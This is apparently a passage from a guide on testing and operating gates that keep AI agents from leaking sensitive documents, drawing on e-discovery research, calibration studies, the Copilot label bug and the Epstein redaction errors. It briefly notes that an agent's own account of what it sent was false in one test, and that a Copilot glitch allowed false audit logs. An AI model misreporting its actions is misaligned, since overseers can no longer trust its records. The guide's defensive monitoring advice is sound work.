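The usual remedy is to have two people judge the sample separately and send their disagreements to the reference reviewer, a step called adjudication. The reference reviewer should also judge a random selection of the documents on which the two agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. If time is short, the second person can judge just part of the sample. Harbison and colleagues gave each barrister 10% of a partner's documents to judge. This quickly showed when two people's judgments were diverging, but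 didn't stop them from diverging. By the 35th batch in one category, one barrister was marking every document relevant, while three colleagues reviewing similar batches marked 3%, 25% and 59%.

A majority vote among three qualified reviewers is another option. In their 2021 article, Grossman and Cormack estimate that if one expert scores 65% recall and 65% precision against another's judgements, a majority of three might score about 75% on each. But a panel costs three times as much as one reviewer, and it can't settle a rule that its members interpret differently.

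The builder should adjudicate documents where the gate and the label agree as well as those where they conflict. If only conflicts were reviewed, every correction would improve the gate's score, and mistakes the two shared would stay hidden. TREC faced a similar problem when it relied on competing teams to appeal against labels. Cormack and colleagues believe that many errors probably went uncorrected in one 2009 topic where teams made few appeals. For that reason, the 2010 rereading included messages whose labels nobody had appealed.

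### Keeping the test blind

Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who know the earlier coding to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer. A reviewer who sees that the gate released a document may likewise look less hard for a reason to block it. Grossman and Cormack warn that nobody can put a limit on the resulting error, so a larger sample won't fix it.

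Even when the gate's decision is hidden, the reference reviewer can guess it from a folder named "released sample", a displayed score or a run of 400 blocked documents. The builder should remove these clues and shuffle the documents. The reviewer still needs the facts that the rule depends on, such as people's roles and the intended recipient.

*Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) presents two ways to build blind judgements into the review process, illustrated with litigation over a collapsed insurer's accounts. Both methods compare the recall of a software-assisted review with the recall people would have achieved by reading everything. They avoid a circular test in which the same decisions train the software, determine when the review stops and serve as the answer key. An organisation could apply the idea by mixing test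 documents into its reviewers' normal work, so that the reviewers don't know which decisions will count towards the gate's score.

A comparison with people also makes the result easier to interpret. Grossman and Cormack's 2020 chapter suggests having a second, equally qualified team judge the same sample, then scoring the team and the software against the same reference judgements. If the gate has a recall of 75% and a competent colleague scores 72%, the problem may be that the rule is hard to apply, not that the gate is bad. If the colleague scores 95%, the gate is more likely to be the problem.

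The test should cover the whole process, including any person who can overrule the initial decision. If a model flags 90% of the sensitive documents and a reviewer leaves 80% of those blocked, the process catches 72% of the sensitive documents, not the 90% that measuring the model alone would give.

### When to test again

Builders often adjust a gate until it does well on the test sample, then report that score. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021) explain a similar bias in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*. If a legal team repeatedly estimates recall and stops reviewing the first time the estimate reaches its target, the true recall is lower, on average, than the estimate. By the same reasoning, if a builder lowers a gate's threshold until it catches 19 of the 20 sensitive documents in a sample, the gate's recall on other documents will average about 90%, not 95%. A builder can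 avoid this bias by adjusting the gate on one sample and keeping another for the final test.

What the organisation has to redo depends on what changed:

- For a new model or prompt, it can reuse the labelled documents if nobody has used them to adjust the gate. Examining the documents on which the old and new versions differ will show what the change did.
- For a new source, such as another department's files, it needs a random sample from that source.
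- For a new rule, the reference reviewer has to judge the affected documents again. This is much quicker if the original labels recorded which part of the rule applied.

Files and habits also change without notice. If 4.4% of documents are sensitive, judging 100 random documents a month would find about 53 sensitive ones a year, enough to notice a large drop in recall but not a small one. Including a few documents from earlier samples helps show whether the gate or the reviewer has changed.

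### Signs of a bad test

A buyer or manager can often spot a weak test from a short description of it:

- It reports only accuracy. The buyer should ask for the four counts, from which anyone can calculate recall and precision.
- The tester enriched the sample with sensitive documents. If half the sample is sensitive, the invented gate's precision rises from 55% to 96% with no change in its error rates. Recall may be inflated too if the tester found the extra documents by searching for words such as "privileged", because those are probably the easiest to catch.
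- It gives no intervals or counts. A gate that caught 12 out of 12 sensitive documents has a measured recall of 100%, but its true recall could plausibly be as low as 76%.
- All the documents came from one custodian, the legal term for the person whose files they are. The general counsel's mailbox contains plenty of legal advice but may reveal little about how the gate handles personnel files or a purchasing manager's email.
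- The documents are famous. Grossman and Cormack noted in 2020 that most e-discovery companies used Enron's email in their demonstrations. A language model may have seen those messages, and discussions of them, during training.

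## Setting thresholds and sending cases to people

A test measures a gate's errors at one threshold. To choose the threshold, the builder needs to know how much worse one kind of error is than the other, which only the organisation can decide.

### From costs to a threshold

Let Cw be the cost of wrongly withholding a harmless document and Cr the cost of wrongly releasing a sensitive one. If a document has a probability p of being sensitive, releasing it has an expected cost of p × Cr, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × Cw. Blocking is cheaper when

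p > Cw / (Cw + Cr)

The right threshold depends only on how many times worse a leak is than a false alarm. If a leak does 50 times as much harm, the threshold is a 1/51 (about 2%) probability that the document is sensitive, so the system should block even a document that is 97% likely to be harmless. A 50% threshold, the default in many classifiers, is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

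In *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?*, Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani invent an example of how lawyers might price each error. The lawyers think that disclosing one privileged document has a 2% chance of forcing a $100,000 settlement, so the expected cost of a leak, Cr, is $2,000. They also think that if they withhold 4% more documents than are really privileged, the court might order them to hand over everything, which would force the same settlement. With 500 privileged documents, they would reach that limit after 20 false alarms, so each false alarm costs $5,000 on average. Because a false alarm costs more than a leak, the threshold for withholding a document is high, at 71%.

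An agent preparing a briefing faces no such sanction. Wrongly withholding a delivery record might delay the purchasing manager by ten minutes, while releasing the lawyer's warning could weaken the company's position for the whole contract, so a high ratio of Cr to Cw is more plausible.

The ratio also depends on the recipient. Suppose a leak is 50 times as bad as a false alarm when the recipient is the supplier, but only twice as bad when it is the finance director. The thresholds are then 2% and 33%, so a document with a 10% chance of being sensitive should go to the finance director but not to the supplier. A gate with a single threshold would make the wrong choice for one of them.

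### When to ask a person

The gate can also send a document to a human reviewer. Suppose a false alarm has a loss of 1, a leak has a loss of 50, and a review has a loss of 0.5, including the delay. Let p be the probability that the document is sensitive. If the reviewer is always right, the expected loss is 50p for releasing the document, 1 − p for blocking it, and 0.5 for sending it to review. Review is therefore better than releasing when p is above 1%, and better than blocking when p is below 50%. The gate should release documents below 1%, send those between 1% and 50% to review, and block the rest.

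Human review reduces losses most at the 2% threshold, where either automatic choice has a loss of about 0.98 and review lowers it by 0.48. Review lowers the loss by only 0.2 at 30%, and doesn't lower it at all at 50%. If reviewers have time for only some of the documents, they should start with those near 2%, even though the software is least sure about those near 50%.

The State Department's limits for diplomatic cables, 1% and 90%, have the same form. With perfect reviewers and accurate probabilities, those limits would minimize the expected loss if a leak were ten times as bad as a false alarm and a review were a tenth as bad as a false alarm.

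Real reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the range in which asking them is worthwhile. This table uses the same costs as before and assumes that every reviewer except the perfect one wrongly blocks 2% of harmless documents.

| Share of sensitive documents the reviewer catches | Ask when the probability is between |
|---|---|
| 100%, with no false alarms | 1% and 50% |
| 99% | 1.1% and 32% |
| 95% | 1.1% and 14% |
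| 80% | 1.3% and 4% |

The upper limit falls quickly because relying on a reviewer who clears one sensitive document in five is riskier than blocking everything that looks suspicious. Under these assumptions, asking a reviewer is never worthwhile if they catch fewer than about 53% of sensitive documents. A builder therefore needs to measure the reviewers' recall before deciding what to send them.

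### Turning scores into probabilities

These calculations work only if the gate's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the documents it scores at 2% are sensitive. Oard and colleagues note that logistic regression usually produces calibrated probabilities, while some other classifiers produce scores that only rank the documents. A builder can convert such scores into probabilities by fitting an S-shaped curve to labelled examples, a method called Platt scaling.

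A calibrated classifier becomes miscalibrated when the share of sensitive documents changes. Suppose a builder trains one on a sample in which half the documents are sensitive, then uses it on a shared drive where 4.4% are. If nothing else differs, a document that scores 50% has about a 4.4% chance of being sensitive, and the 2% threshold corresponds to a score of about 30%. A builder who set the threshold at a score of 2% would block far too many documents.

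A builder can score a language model's confidence by asking the model how confident it is, reading the probability it assigned to the word "block" or "release", or running it several times and counting the answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that these scores aren't interchangeable, since a model can have well-calibrated word probabilities but poorly calibrated statements of confidence, or the reverse. Studies disagree about which score is better, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) shows that the result can depend on how researchers measure it.

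Models tend to state high confidence however well they perform. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to state its confidence while classifying text. On one dataset, it used only eight values, from 60% to 98%, and more than half of its confidence scores were exactly 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores also clustered on a few values. A gate that took such scores at face value could never rate a document as less than 2% likely to be sensitive, so a threshold just under 2% would block every document.

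Having so few values also means that people have to review more cases. To reach 98% accuracy on that dataset, a builder would have to set aside 39.7% of the cases, because the next available threshold set aside 23.6% and fell just short. Merdjanovska and colleagues found a simple way to cut this share to 28.1%. They averaged the digits the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities, which produced hundreds of distinct values. However, some commercial services don't reveal those probabilities.

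The extra values didn't make the confidence figures match accuracy more closely. Researchers measure this mismatch, called calibration error, by grouping predictions by confidence and averaging the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. Across four datasets, the error was about 23 percentage points with or without the extra values, and 22 points for confidence figures chosen at random.

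Training can reduce calibration error. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) tested three small Qwen3 models on deciding whether prompts were safe, which is closer to a gate's task. On one dataset, the untrained models had calibration errors of 16 to 24 points. Fine-tuning them on 500 labelled examples reduced this to between 4 and 5 points. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, made the models slightly more accurate but left the error at 11 to 12 points. Yaldiz and colleagues explain that a reasoning model has already made its decision before it writes its answer, so the answer gets a probability close to 100% even when the question is difficult.

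Another approach is to read a model's internal estimate of its own accuracy and adjust its stated confidence to match. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this improved calibration by a factor of four to seven, but the method requires access to the model's internal workings.

An average error of four points may be too large for a gate with a 2% threshold, which has to distinguish documents at 1% from those at 3%. The error near the threshold may be smaller or larger than the average. These experiments didn't involve confidential files, and they used small or older models. Today's best models may do better, but a builder would have to check.

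*When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?* describes a simple check that works with any score. The builder sorts documents into bands by score, has a reviewer judge a random sample from each band, and uses the share found to be sensitive as the probability that a document in that band is sensitive. The low bands need the largest samples. To be 95% confident that less than 1% of a band is sensitive, the reviewer has to judge 299 randomly chosen documents from it and find none sensitive.

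### Choosing which documents people read

MINECORE, a method developed by Oard and colleagues, extends the cost calculation to the three outcomes of a legal review (handing a document over, logging it as privileged, or withholding it as unresponsive) and to two kinds of reviewer:

1. One classifier estimates the probability that each document is responsive, and another estimates the probability that it is privileged. Assuming the two are independent, the software multiplies them to get the probability that each outcome is the right one.
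2. The lawyers set a cost for each of the six possible mistakes, such as handing over a document that belongs in the log. The software provisionally picks the outcome with the lowest expected cost.
3. The software calculates how much the expected cost of each document would fall if a junior reviewer settled whether it is responsive, then subtracts the reviewer's fee. Junior reviewers read the documents in order of expected saving and stop when the next one would save nothing.
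4. The software updates the probabilities and does the same for privilege, with senior reviewers and a higher fee.
5. The software picks the cheapest outcome again for every document, including those that nobody has read.

Three e-discovery experts each supplied costs with a real case in mind. All three put the fees at $1 for a responsiveness check and $5 for a privilege check. The thresholds and review ranges in this table follow from their figures for a document already known to be responsive.

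| | First expert | Second expert | Third expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handing over a privileged document | $600 | $100 | $1,000 |
| Logging a document that isn't privileged | $150 | $10 | $1 |
| Threshold for logging instead of handing over | 20% | 9% | 0.1% |
| Range in which a privilege check is worthwhile | 0.8–97% | 5–50% | None |
| Median total cost with MINECORE | $73,000 | $24,000 | $10,000 |
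| Extra cost if nobody reads anything | 29% | 2% | 0% |
| Extra cost if people read everything | 235% | 893% | 2,416% |

MINECORE sent no documents to people under the third expert's costs, even though that expert put the highest cost on a leak. Wrongly logging a document costs only $1, so paying a lawyer $5 to avoid it makes no sense. An organisation that cares only about leaks would likewise block every doubtful document, so the main reason to ask people is that false alarms also matter.

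Under the first expert's costs, a document with a 30% chance of being privileged has an expected cost of $180 if the lawyers hand it over and $105 if they log it. Logging is the better of the two, even though the document probably isn't privileged. But that expert put the cost of wrongly withholding a responsive document without logging it at only $15, so leaving it out would be cheaper still. Lawyers aren't allowed to do that with a document they know is responsive. A builder should check that following a cost table wouldn't break the organisation's rules.

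Oard and colleagues tested MINECORE on 199,328 Reuters news stories instead of real privilege decisions, because no public collection had suitable labels for both responsiveness and privilege. They used 120 pairs of news topics to stand in for the two categories. In one pair, stories about domestic politics counted as responsive and those about commerce and industry as privileged. The results therefore show that the method can save money when its assumptions hold, but not how much a law firm would save.

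The experiment also tested the common practice of sending people the cases the software is least sure about. Reviewers read as many documents as under MINECORE, but these were the ones with probabilities closest to 50%. Under the first expert's costs, this was 47% more expensive than MINECORE and more expensive than having nobody read anything. This method ignored costs both when choosing documents for review and when deciding about the rest.

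MINECORE also treats every reviewer's judgment as correct. Oard and colleagues acknowledge that this makes human review look better than it is. *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?* suggests measuring reviewers' error rates and including the cost of their mistakes, as in the earlier table of reviewers with different recall.

The method also adds up the harm from each mistake as if it were independent of the other mistakes, which may not be true of leaks. Once the supplier has read the lawyer's warning, leaking a second copy does little further damage. In a lawsuit, the total harm can also rise suddenly, because a court may forgive a few errors but punish a pattern of them.

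### Errors across a collection and across tasks

In a large collection, small differences in error rates affect many documents. Suppose an organisation has 100,000 documents, of which 4,400 (4.4%) are sensitive. The first gate in this table has the recall and precision of the 2010 TREC privilege run with the highest recall, and the second is a better, hypothetical gate. The last row again counts a false alarm as 1 and a leak as 50.

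| | Recall 0.715, precision 0.264 | Recall 0.90, precision 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents wrongly released | About 1,250 | 440 |
| Harmless documents wrongly withheld | About 8,800 | 3,960 |
| Total cost | About 71,500 | About 26,000 |

Blocking all 100,000 documents would produce a loss of 95,600, and the first gate's loss is only about a quarter lower. The second gate is much better on both measures, but it still wrongly releases 440 documents.

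Having people recheck everything the second gate blocked would not help. Reading all 7,920 documents would cost 3,960, exactly what releasing the harmless ones would save. If the reviewers also mistakenly cleared 5% of the sensitive documents, the 198 additional leaks would cost another 9,900. Checking only the blocked documents with the lowest scores could still be worthwhile, because a larger share of those are harmless.

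An agent uses many documents, so its chances of a leak accumulate. Suppose that for each task it draws 50 documents at random from this collection and passes on material from every one that the gate lets through. With 90% recall, each document has a 0.44% chance of being both sensitive and missed. The chance of at least one leak per task is

1 − (1 − 0.044 × 0.10)⁵⁰ ≈ 20%

If the gate has 99% recall, the agent has about a 2% chance of leaking something in each task, and about a 36% chance over 20 such tasks. Keeping the risk to 1% per task would require a recall of about 99.5%. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence, the gate would have to catch every sensitive document in a random sample containing 598 of them.

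The calculation assumes that the gate's misses are independent, but they often aren't. If the gate doesn't recognise a new law firm, it may miss every email from that firm. With 90% recall, the expected number of leaked documents is still 0.22 per task, but the leaks are concentrated in fewer tasks, with more documents leaked in each.

The documents an agent retrieves for a real task aren't a random selection either. If 20% of the documents it retrieves for the supplier's briefing are sensitive, a gate with 90% recall will let at least one sensitive document through in about 64% of tasks.

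### How predictions affect reviewers

A person who checks the gate's decisions usually sees what the gate has decided. McDonald, Macdonald and Ounis, in *How the Accuracy and Confidence of Sensitivity Classification Affects Digital Sensitivity Review*, studied how seeing the decision affects the person's own judgement. Their eight participants knew about politics or international relations and about freedom-of-information law, but weren't professional reviewers. After an hour of training and some practice, each read 60 British government documents, looking for personal information and anything that might harm international relations. Expert reviewers from government departments had already judged the documents.

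The participants read 20 documents without predictions, 20 with predictions from an imperfect classifier, and 20 with predictions that always matched the expert's decision. Each set contained five sensitive documents. The researchers simulated the imperfect classifier, which caught three of the five sensitive documents and wrongly flagged three of the other 15.

| | No predictions | Imperfect predictions | Perfect predictions |
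|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive documents caught | 32.5% | 57.5% | 85.0% |
| Harmless documents cleared | 68.3% | 80.0% | 77.5% |
| Words read per minute | 151 | 260 | 244 |

Without predictions, the participants did no better than chance, flagging 32.5% of the sensitive documents and 31.7% of the harmless ones. Even with a carefully chosen threshold, sending doubtful cases to people like these would waste their time.

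With imperfect predictions, the participants improved a lot and read much faster. But on average they did almost exactly as well as the classifier, which caught 60% of the sensitive documents and cleared 80% of the harmless ones. Individual participants caught between 40% and 80% of the sensitive documents, so they weren't simply copying the classifier. Using the classifier alone would still have given the organisation about the same error rates.

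Even when the classifier's predictions were all correct, no participant agreed with every one, and participants overruled it on 15% of the sensitive documents. If their decisions had been final, those documents would have been leaked, whereas the classifier alone would have leaked none.

McDonald and colleagues also showed people the classifier's confidence score for each prediction. People agreed with the classifier somewhat more often when the score was high, but the differences between individual confidence levels weren't statistically significant. They read faster when they agreed with the classifier, whether its score was high or low.

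The study was small, with only 40 judgements of sensitive documents in each condition. Each condition also used a different set of 20 documents, so the documents shown without predictions may have been harder to judge. Without help, professional reviewers would presumably have done better than the participants, and they might have gained less from the predictions. The experts' decisions were also open to dispute, because only one expert had judged each document, and in an earlier test such experts had agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.55).

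### Reviewers who miss what the agent reveals

A person approving an agent's message may be thinking about how well it is written rather than what it reveals. For *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) surveyed 300 people in the United States. They asked each participant to write a message, such as a reply to a friend or a post for colleagues, and then showed them an agent's version, which always contained sensitive details. In one case, a therapist's post described a patient's recovery.

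Nearly half the participants (48%) preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. Zhang and colleagues then asked participants which details would be harmful to share. By their answers, harmful disclosures would have risen from 15.7% in their own drafts to 38.4% if they sent the agent's version only when they preferred it, and to 55.0% if they also sent it when they liked both. Only 28.3% chose their own draft and mentioned privacy as a reason. Others commented on things like tone or catchy wording.

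Many people failed to object to disclosures that they themselves considered harmful, so an "approve and send" button is a weak safeguard. The study didn't measure how often people would approve leaks in ordinary use, where most messages may be harmless, because the researchers deliberately chose messages that leaked and didn't mention privacy until people had made their choice.

The person should instead get a specific question. For the supplier's briefing, the question could be whether the supplier may see the sentence about late-delivery penalties. The gate could display that sentence with a note that it comes from a lawyer's email and that the recipient works for the supplier. Extra information can have side effects, though. In Vinjumur's six-lawyer study, the highlights, which included people's roles, generally raised recall but lowered precision.

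People can also defer to a model's reasons when those reasons are wrong. In the study of phone permissions, participants who had disagreed with the model switched to its decision about half the time. To limit this, the gate could show its prediction only after the person has recorded their own judgement. Reviewers would probably then work more slowly than those who saw predictions from the start in the British study, so this may make sense only for the most damaging documents.

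### Too many alerts

A low threshold sends people mostly harmless documents. At the bottom of the range where asking a person is worthwhile, 99 of every 100 alerts are false. Reviewers who see so few real cases may start clearing alerts without reading them properly, a problem known as alert fatigue.

There is less direct evidence of this in document review than of people missing leaks in a draft. *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?* cites a finding by Adam Roegiest and Gordon Cormack that reviewers judge the same document differently depending on whether they see it among many positive examples or few. A reviewer's recall on a test batch full of sensitive documents may therefore not hold for a queue of mostly harmless ones.

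Suppose the gate sends reviewers 5,000 documents, of which 150 (3%) are sensitive, and the costs are the same as before. The reviewers wrongly block 2% of the harmless documents.

| Share of sensitive documents reviewers catch | Sensitive documents they release | Total cost, including review |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | About 8 | About 2,970 |
| 80% | 30 | About 4,100 |
| 60% | 60 | About 5,600 |

Blocking all 5,000 documents without reading them would cost 4,850. If fatigue lowered the reviewers' recall below about 70%, the organisation would do better to block all the documents than to have them reviewed.

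The builder can detect such a drop by occasionally adding documents that the reference reviewer has already judged sensitive and counting how many the reviewers catch. The builder can also reduce the number of alerts without raising the threshold, by grouping the messages in an email thread into one question and reusing earlier answers. McDonald and colleagues asked participants to highlight the sensitive passage and explain each decision in a comment. A builder could similarly require a short reason for every release, since an alert is easier to dismiss unread when it takes only one click.

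## Preparing for documents that are wrongly released or withheld

Even a gate with a sensible threshold and attentive reviewers will release some sensitive documents and block some harmless ones. The organisation should decide beforehand who will correct these mistakes and how. US courts have had to settle this for discovery, because lawyers who hand over millions of pages usually include a few they meant to withhold.

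### When lawyers hand over the wrong document

Giving a privileged document to an opponent can waive the privilege, so the client can no longer use it to keep the document out of the case. Murphy (2011), in *Federal Rule of Evidence 502*, describes an older rule that treated even an accidental handover as a complete waiver. Some courts were more lenient and weighed the precautions taken, the number and extent of the disclosures, any delay in correcting them, and fairness.

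Judge Grimm applied the milder test in the 2008 case about the seventy keywords, *Victor Stanley, Inc. v. Creative Pipe, Inc.*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland. According to his opinion, the defendants had foreseen the danger of accidental disclosure and asked the court to approve a clawback agreement, under which the other side would return privileged documents it received by mistake. When the deadline was extended by four months, they dropped the request and promised to review every document individually.

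Instead, they ran their keywords over the files with searchable text and apparently handed over whatever the keywords didn't flag. Most of the data had no searchable text, so a lawyer and one of the defendants read the page titles of those files and opened a document only if its title suggested privilege. Grimm wrote that the only prudent way to test a keyword search is to sample both the documents it flags and those it doesn't, and he found no evidence that anyone had done so. The defendants lost any protection for all 165 documents in dispute.

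Grimm also read the 165 documents the defendants claimed were privileged and found that many had never qualified for protection. These included product photographs of benches and a trash can, and emails from the opponent's lawyer. Others contained real legal advice that the defendants had failed to withhold.

Less than four months later, Congress' *Public Law 110–322* (2008) created Federal Rule of Evidence 502 to spare litigants the risk of losing a privilege through a single mistake. Under Rule 502(b), an accidental disclosure in a federal case doesn't waive the privilege if its holder took reasonable steps to prevent it and promptly took reasonable steps to correct it. The Tennessee Courts later adopted the same conditions. Creative Pipe would probably have lost under the new rule too, because it couldn't show that its precautions were reasonable.

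Under the official note to Rule 502, screening for privilege with advanced analytical software may count as a reasonable step, depending on the circumstances. The note predates today's language models, but its wording seems broad enough to include them. A company relying on the note would still want the test results that Creative Pipe lacked.

A judge can also order under Rule 502(d) that disclosures connected with the case won't waive privilege, in that case or in other federal and state proceedings. The order can apply regardless of how careful the review was, so the two sides don't need to argue about that afterwards. Phillips, Hunt & Walker's *Fed. R. Evid. 502* describes the whole rule as an attempt to control the cost of privilege review in large cases.

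Even if the privilege survives, lawyers still have to get the document back, and they do this through the clawback procedure in Rule 26(b)(5)(B) of the civil procedure rules (*Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery*). The side that released the document tells the recipient that it is privileged and why. The recipient must promptly return, set aside or destroy every copy, and must not use or disclose the contents until the claim is resolved. If the recipient has already passed the document on, it must take reasonable steps to retrieve it. The recipient can also ask the court to decide whether the claim is valid.

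Sometimes the recipient notices the mistake first. Under the American Bar Association's model ethics rule, *Rule 4.4*, a lawyer who knows or should know that someone sent a document by accident must promptly notify the sender. Hricik (2019) points out in *New York City Bar Opinion on Receipt of Inadvertently Sent Documents* that the rule leaves open what the lawyer may do with the document. Under Arizona's version, the lawyer must also leave things as they are for a reasonable time so that the sender can act, according to *4.4:300 Receipt of Inadvertently Transmitted Documents*.

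A recipient can behave properly and still benefit from a mistaken release. Creative Pipe's opponents set aside the documents that looked privileged and reported them each time they found more. They then successfully argued that the privilege had been lost.

These rules would be little help if an agent put the lawyer's warning about the late-delivery penalties into the supplier's briefing. Rule 502(b) covers disclosures made in federal proceedings or to federal agencies, and Rule 26 governs lawsuits. The company could get some of the same protection from a clause in its supplier contracts requiring each side to report, return and not use anything it receives by mistake, but the supplier would still know what the lawyer thinks.

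### The labels that Copilot ignored

In June 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced a control that would stop its Copilot assistant from processing emails with certain sensitivity labels. The following January, the control failed for emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders.

Microsoft blamed a "code issue" for Copilot's summaries of confidential emails in an advisory dated 3 February 2026. Customers had first reported the fault on 21 January, according to *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information*, so it lasted at least 13 days and may have started earlier. According to TechInformed, public copies of Microsoft's incident record don't show when the fault began, how many customers it affected or how many emails Copilot processed. Microsoft fixed the fault with a configuration update, according to CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential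 Emails*.

Briefly's *Microsoft error sees confidential emails exposed to AI tool Copilot* quotes Microsoft's defence that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. Even if that is true, the labels were supposed to keep the assistant from using an email even when the person asking was entitled to read it. A user who didn't know where a summary came from could have pasted it into a message to someone else. TechRadar adds that Copilot could presumably read whole threads in those folders, including other people's messages.

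A better model wouldn't have helped, because the label check failed, not the model's judgement. The easiest protection is a daily test. The builder puts a labelled email containing a unique phrase in every folder the agent can reach, asks the agent about it, and alerts someone if the phrase appears in the answer. Testing only the inbox would have missed this bug, which didn't affect inboxes.

### The Epstein files

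In November 2025, a law ordered the US Justice Department to publish its files on Jeffrey Epstein, a financier who died in jail in 2019 while facing sex-trafficking charges. The department had 30 days and could black out details that identified victims. Its letter to Congress, *Epstein Files Transparency Act* (2026), describes one of the largest document reviews on public record.

Officials collected more than six million pages and had released nearly 3.5 million by 30 January. More than 500 people did the first review, about one for every 12,000 pages collected. Forty specialist attorneys then checked samples of their work, and federal prosecutors in New York and Florida ran further checks, including searches for victims' names. The department warned that "inconsistencies will likely exist" in how reviewers had applied redactions.

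Three days after the January release, the department said it had withdrawn several thousand documents and media files. Victims' lawyers had told a judge that careless redactions had turned the lives of nearly 100 people "upside down". Sisak, Neumeister and Marcelo (2026) report in *Government says it's fixing thousands of documents in Epstein-related files* that the exposed material included names, email addresses and nude photographs with visible faces. One woman said she had received death threats after 51 entries included her banking details.

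According to Michigan Public's *DOJ admits redaction errors in Epstein docs* (2026), reviewers blacked out some names in one copy of a file and left them visible in another. Some redactions were only thin lines through the text, and readers could remove others by double-clicking. In some cases, a victim's first name appeared in one document and her surname in another.

The reviewers' instructions help explain some of this. The Justice Department's *Attorney Review Protocol for Epstein Files* (2026) warned that the software that highlighted victims' names could miss misspellings and didn't work on Excel or image files. Reviewers had to check those by eye against a confidential list. That list was incomplete, and victims and their lawyers were still supplying new names, nicknames and email addresses after the release.

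Few of these errors involved a difficult judgement about what was sensitive. Searching the finished files for every name on the list would have caught some of them, and trying to copy the text from under the black boxes would have caught others. An agent's output can also contain information that is easy to miss, for example in a hidden spreadsheet column, tracked changes or the older messages below a reply. The final check therefore has to cover the exact file the recipient will get.

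Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, said the errors affected about 0.001% of the materials, which would be 35 of the 3.5 million pages. The next day, the department reported withdrawing thousands of documents, which is hard to reconcile with his figure even if some of them contained no errors. The percentage also has the same weakness as elusion, because it doesn't show what share of the victims' details the reviewers missed.

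After complaints, the department changed its process and now takes a document down as soon as a victim flags it. It then reviews the document and aims to repost a redacted version within 24 to 36 hours. Removing the document first makes sense because it would otherwise stay exposed during the review. But the department also asked the victims' lawyers to flag each exposed document. One of the lawyers, Brad Edwards, told Good Morning America that this was "an impossible job". The organisation that made the mistake has the search tools, so one report from a victim should be enough for it to look for every copy.

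More evidence about the review may follow. The department's inspector general began an audit in April, and a judge in a lawsuit over the redactions ordered the department to produce its records by 1 December. A sworn statement in that case identified the review software as Everlaw, which offers generative AI tools, but Raw Story's *DOJ’s 'egregious' Jeffrey Epstein redactions flagged by legal expert* (2026) says it was unclear whether reviewers had used them.

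### Preparing an agent for leaks

An agent that writes supplier briefings doesn't need personnel files, so its account shouldn't have permission to open them. This restriction works even if the model misjudges how sensitive a document is. It can still fail, as Copilot's label control did, so the files that would do the most damage if released need two protections that a single bug can't disable at once, such as a label check and a folder that the agent's account can't open.

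The mail system should check recipients' addresses instead of trusting the agent to do so. For this briefing, it could accept addresses at the company and that one supplier, and hold messages to anyone else. This would stop the agent from sending one supplier's prices to another, but it wouldn't stop the agent from sending the lawyer's warning to the intended supplier, so the gate still has to check the contents.

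Holding messages to outsiders in a queue for half an hour is useful only if they are checked during that time. Software could compare the finished message with passages that the gate has blocked, and the purchasing manager could recheck the recipient list. Urgent messages will need a way to skip the queue with a named person's approval. Otherwise, employees will probably start copying the agent's text into their own email.

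Each log entry should record the document version, the recipient, the gate's decision, the rule behind it and what the agent actually sent. The mail and file systems should write these entries, since an agent's own account can be false, as it was in the test with the faulty headphones. GRIP's *Copilot chatbot read and summarized confidential emails says Microsoft* also mentions an earlier Copilot glitch that allowed false audit logs. Entries should point to sensitive passages without quoting them, so that the log doesn't become another sensitive document.

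If the agent shares links instead of attachments, the organisation can later cut off access to a wrongly released file and see who has opened it. It also needs to search the agent's memory, drafts, any search index and messages to other agents, because a summary can survive after someone deletes the original email. To test whether this works, staff can send a harmless marked document to an outside test account and time how long a colleague takes to find and remove every copy.

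The agent also needs to know what to do when it opens something by mistake. Arizona's rule for lawyers is a good model, and an organisation could adapt it like this:

> If you open a document that you aren't allowed to use, stop the task. Don't quote it, summarise it, act on it or give it to another agent. Tell the document's owner which file you opened and how you found it. Leave the file unchanged and wait for a decision.

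If an AI agent opens a document it shouldn't have seen, the builder can discard the agent's working session and restart the task from a point before it opened the file, whereas a lawyer can't forget what they have read. Restarting also prevents a less obvious leak, in which the agent doesn't quote the document but leaves the penalties off its list of issues because of what it read. This works only if the agent hasn't saved notes about the document where the new session can read them.

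Some damage will remain however quickly the organisation acts.

| What leaked | What the organisation can do | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| A password or card number | Replace it | Anything a thief did with it first |
| The lawyer's warning | Ask for the email back and try to preserve the privilege | The supplier's knowledge that the penalties are weak |
| A victim's name or an employee's medical record | Take it down and ask recipients to delete it | Copies that people have saved, and any threats or distress |
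| A plan to close an office | Announce the plan early | Employees having learned it from a rumour |

Retrieval plans are therefore a poor reason to relax the threshold for the last three kinds of document. A password is different because replacing it quickly can prevent nearly all the harm. The organisation should account for this difference when it estimates the harm from each kind of leak.

Leaks can also harm people who have nothing to do with the original matter. Three brothers on trial in an unrelated case asked for a mistrial because their names appeared in the Epstein files. The judge questioned the jurors one by one before refusing the request.

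### Getting wrongly withheld documents released

Withholding a document can also do permanent harm. Suppose the gate hides the lawyer's email warning from the purchasing manager, who is entitled to read it. The manager might give up a price cut to keep the penalty clause, and learn only after signing that the company probably can't enforce the clause. Nobody would report this as a security incident, and the manager might never find out that the warning existed.

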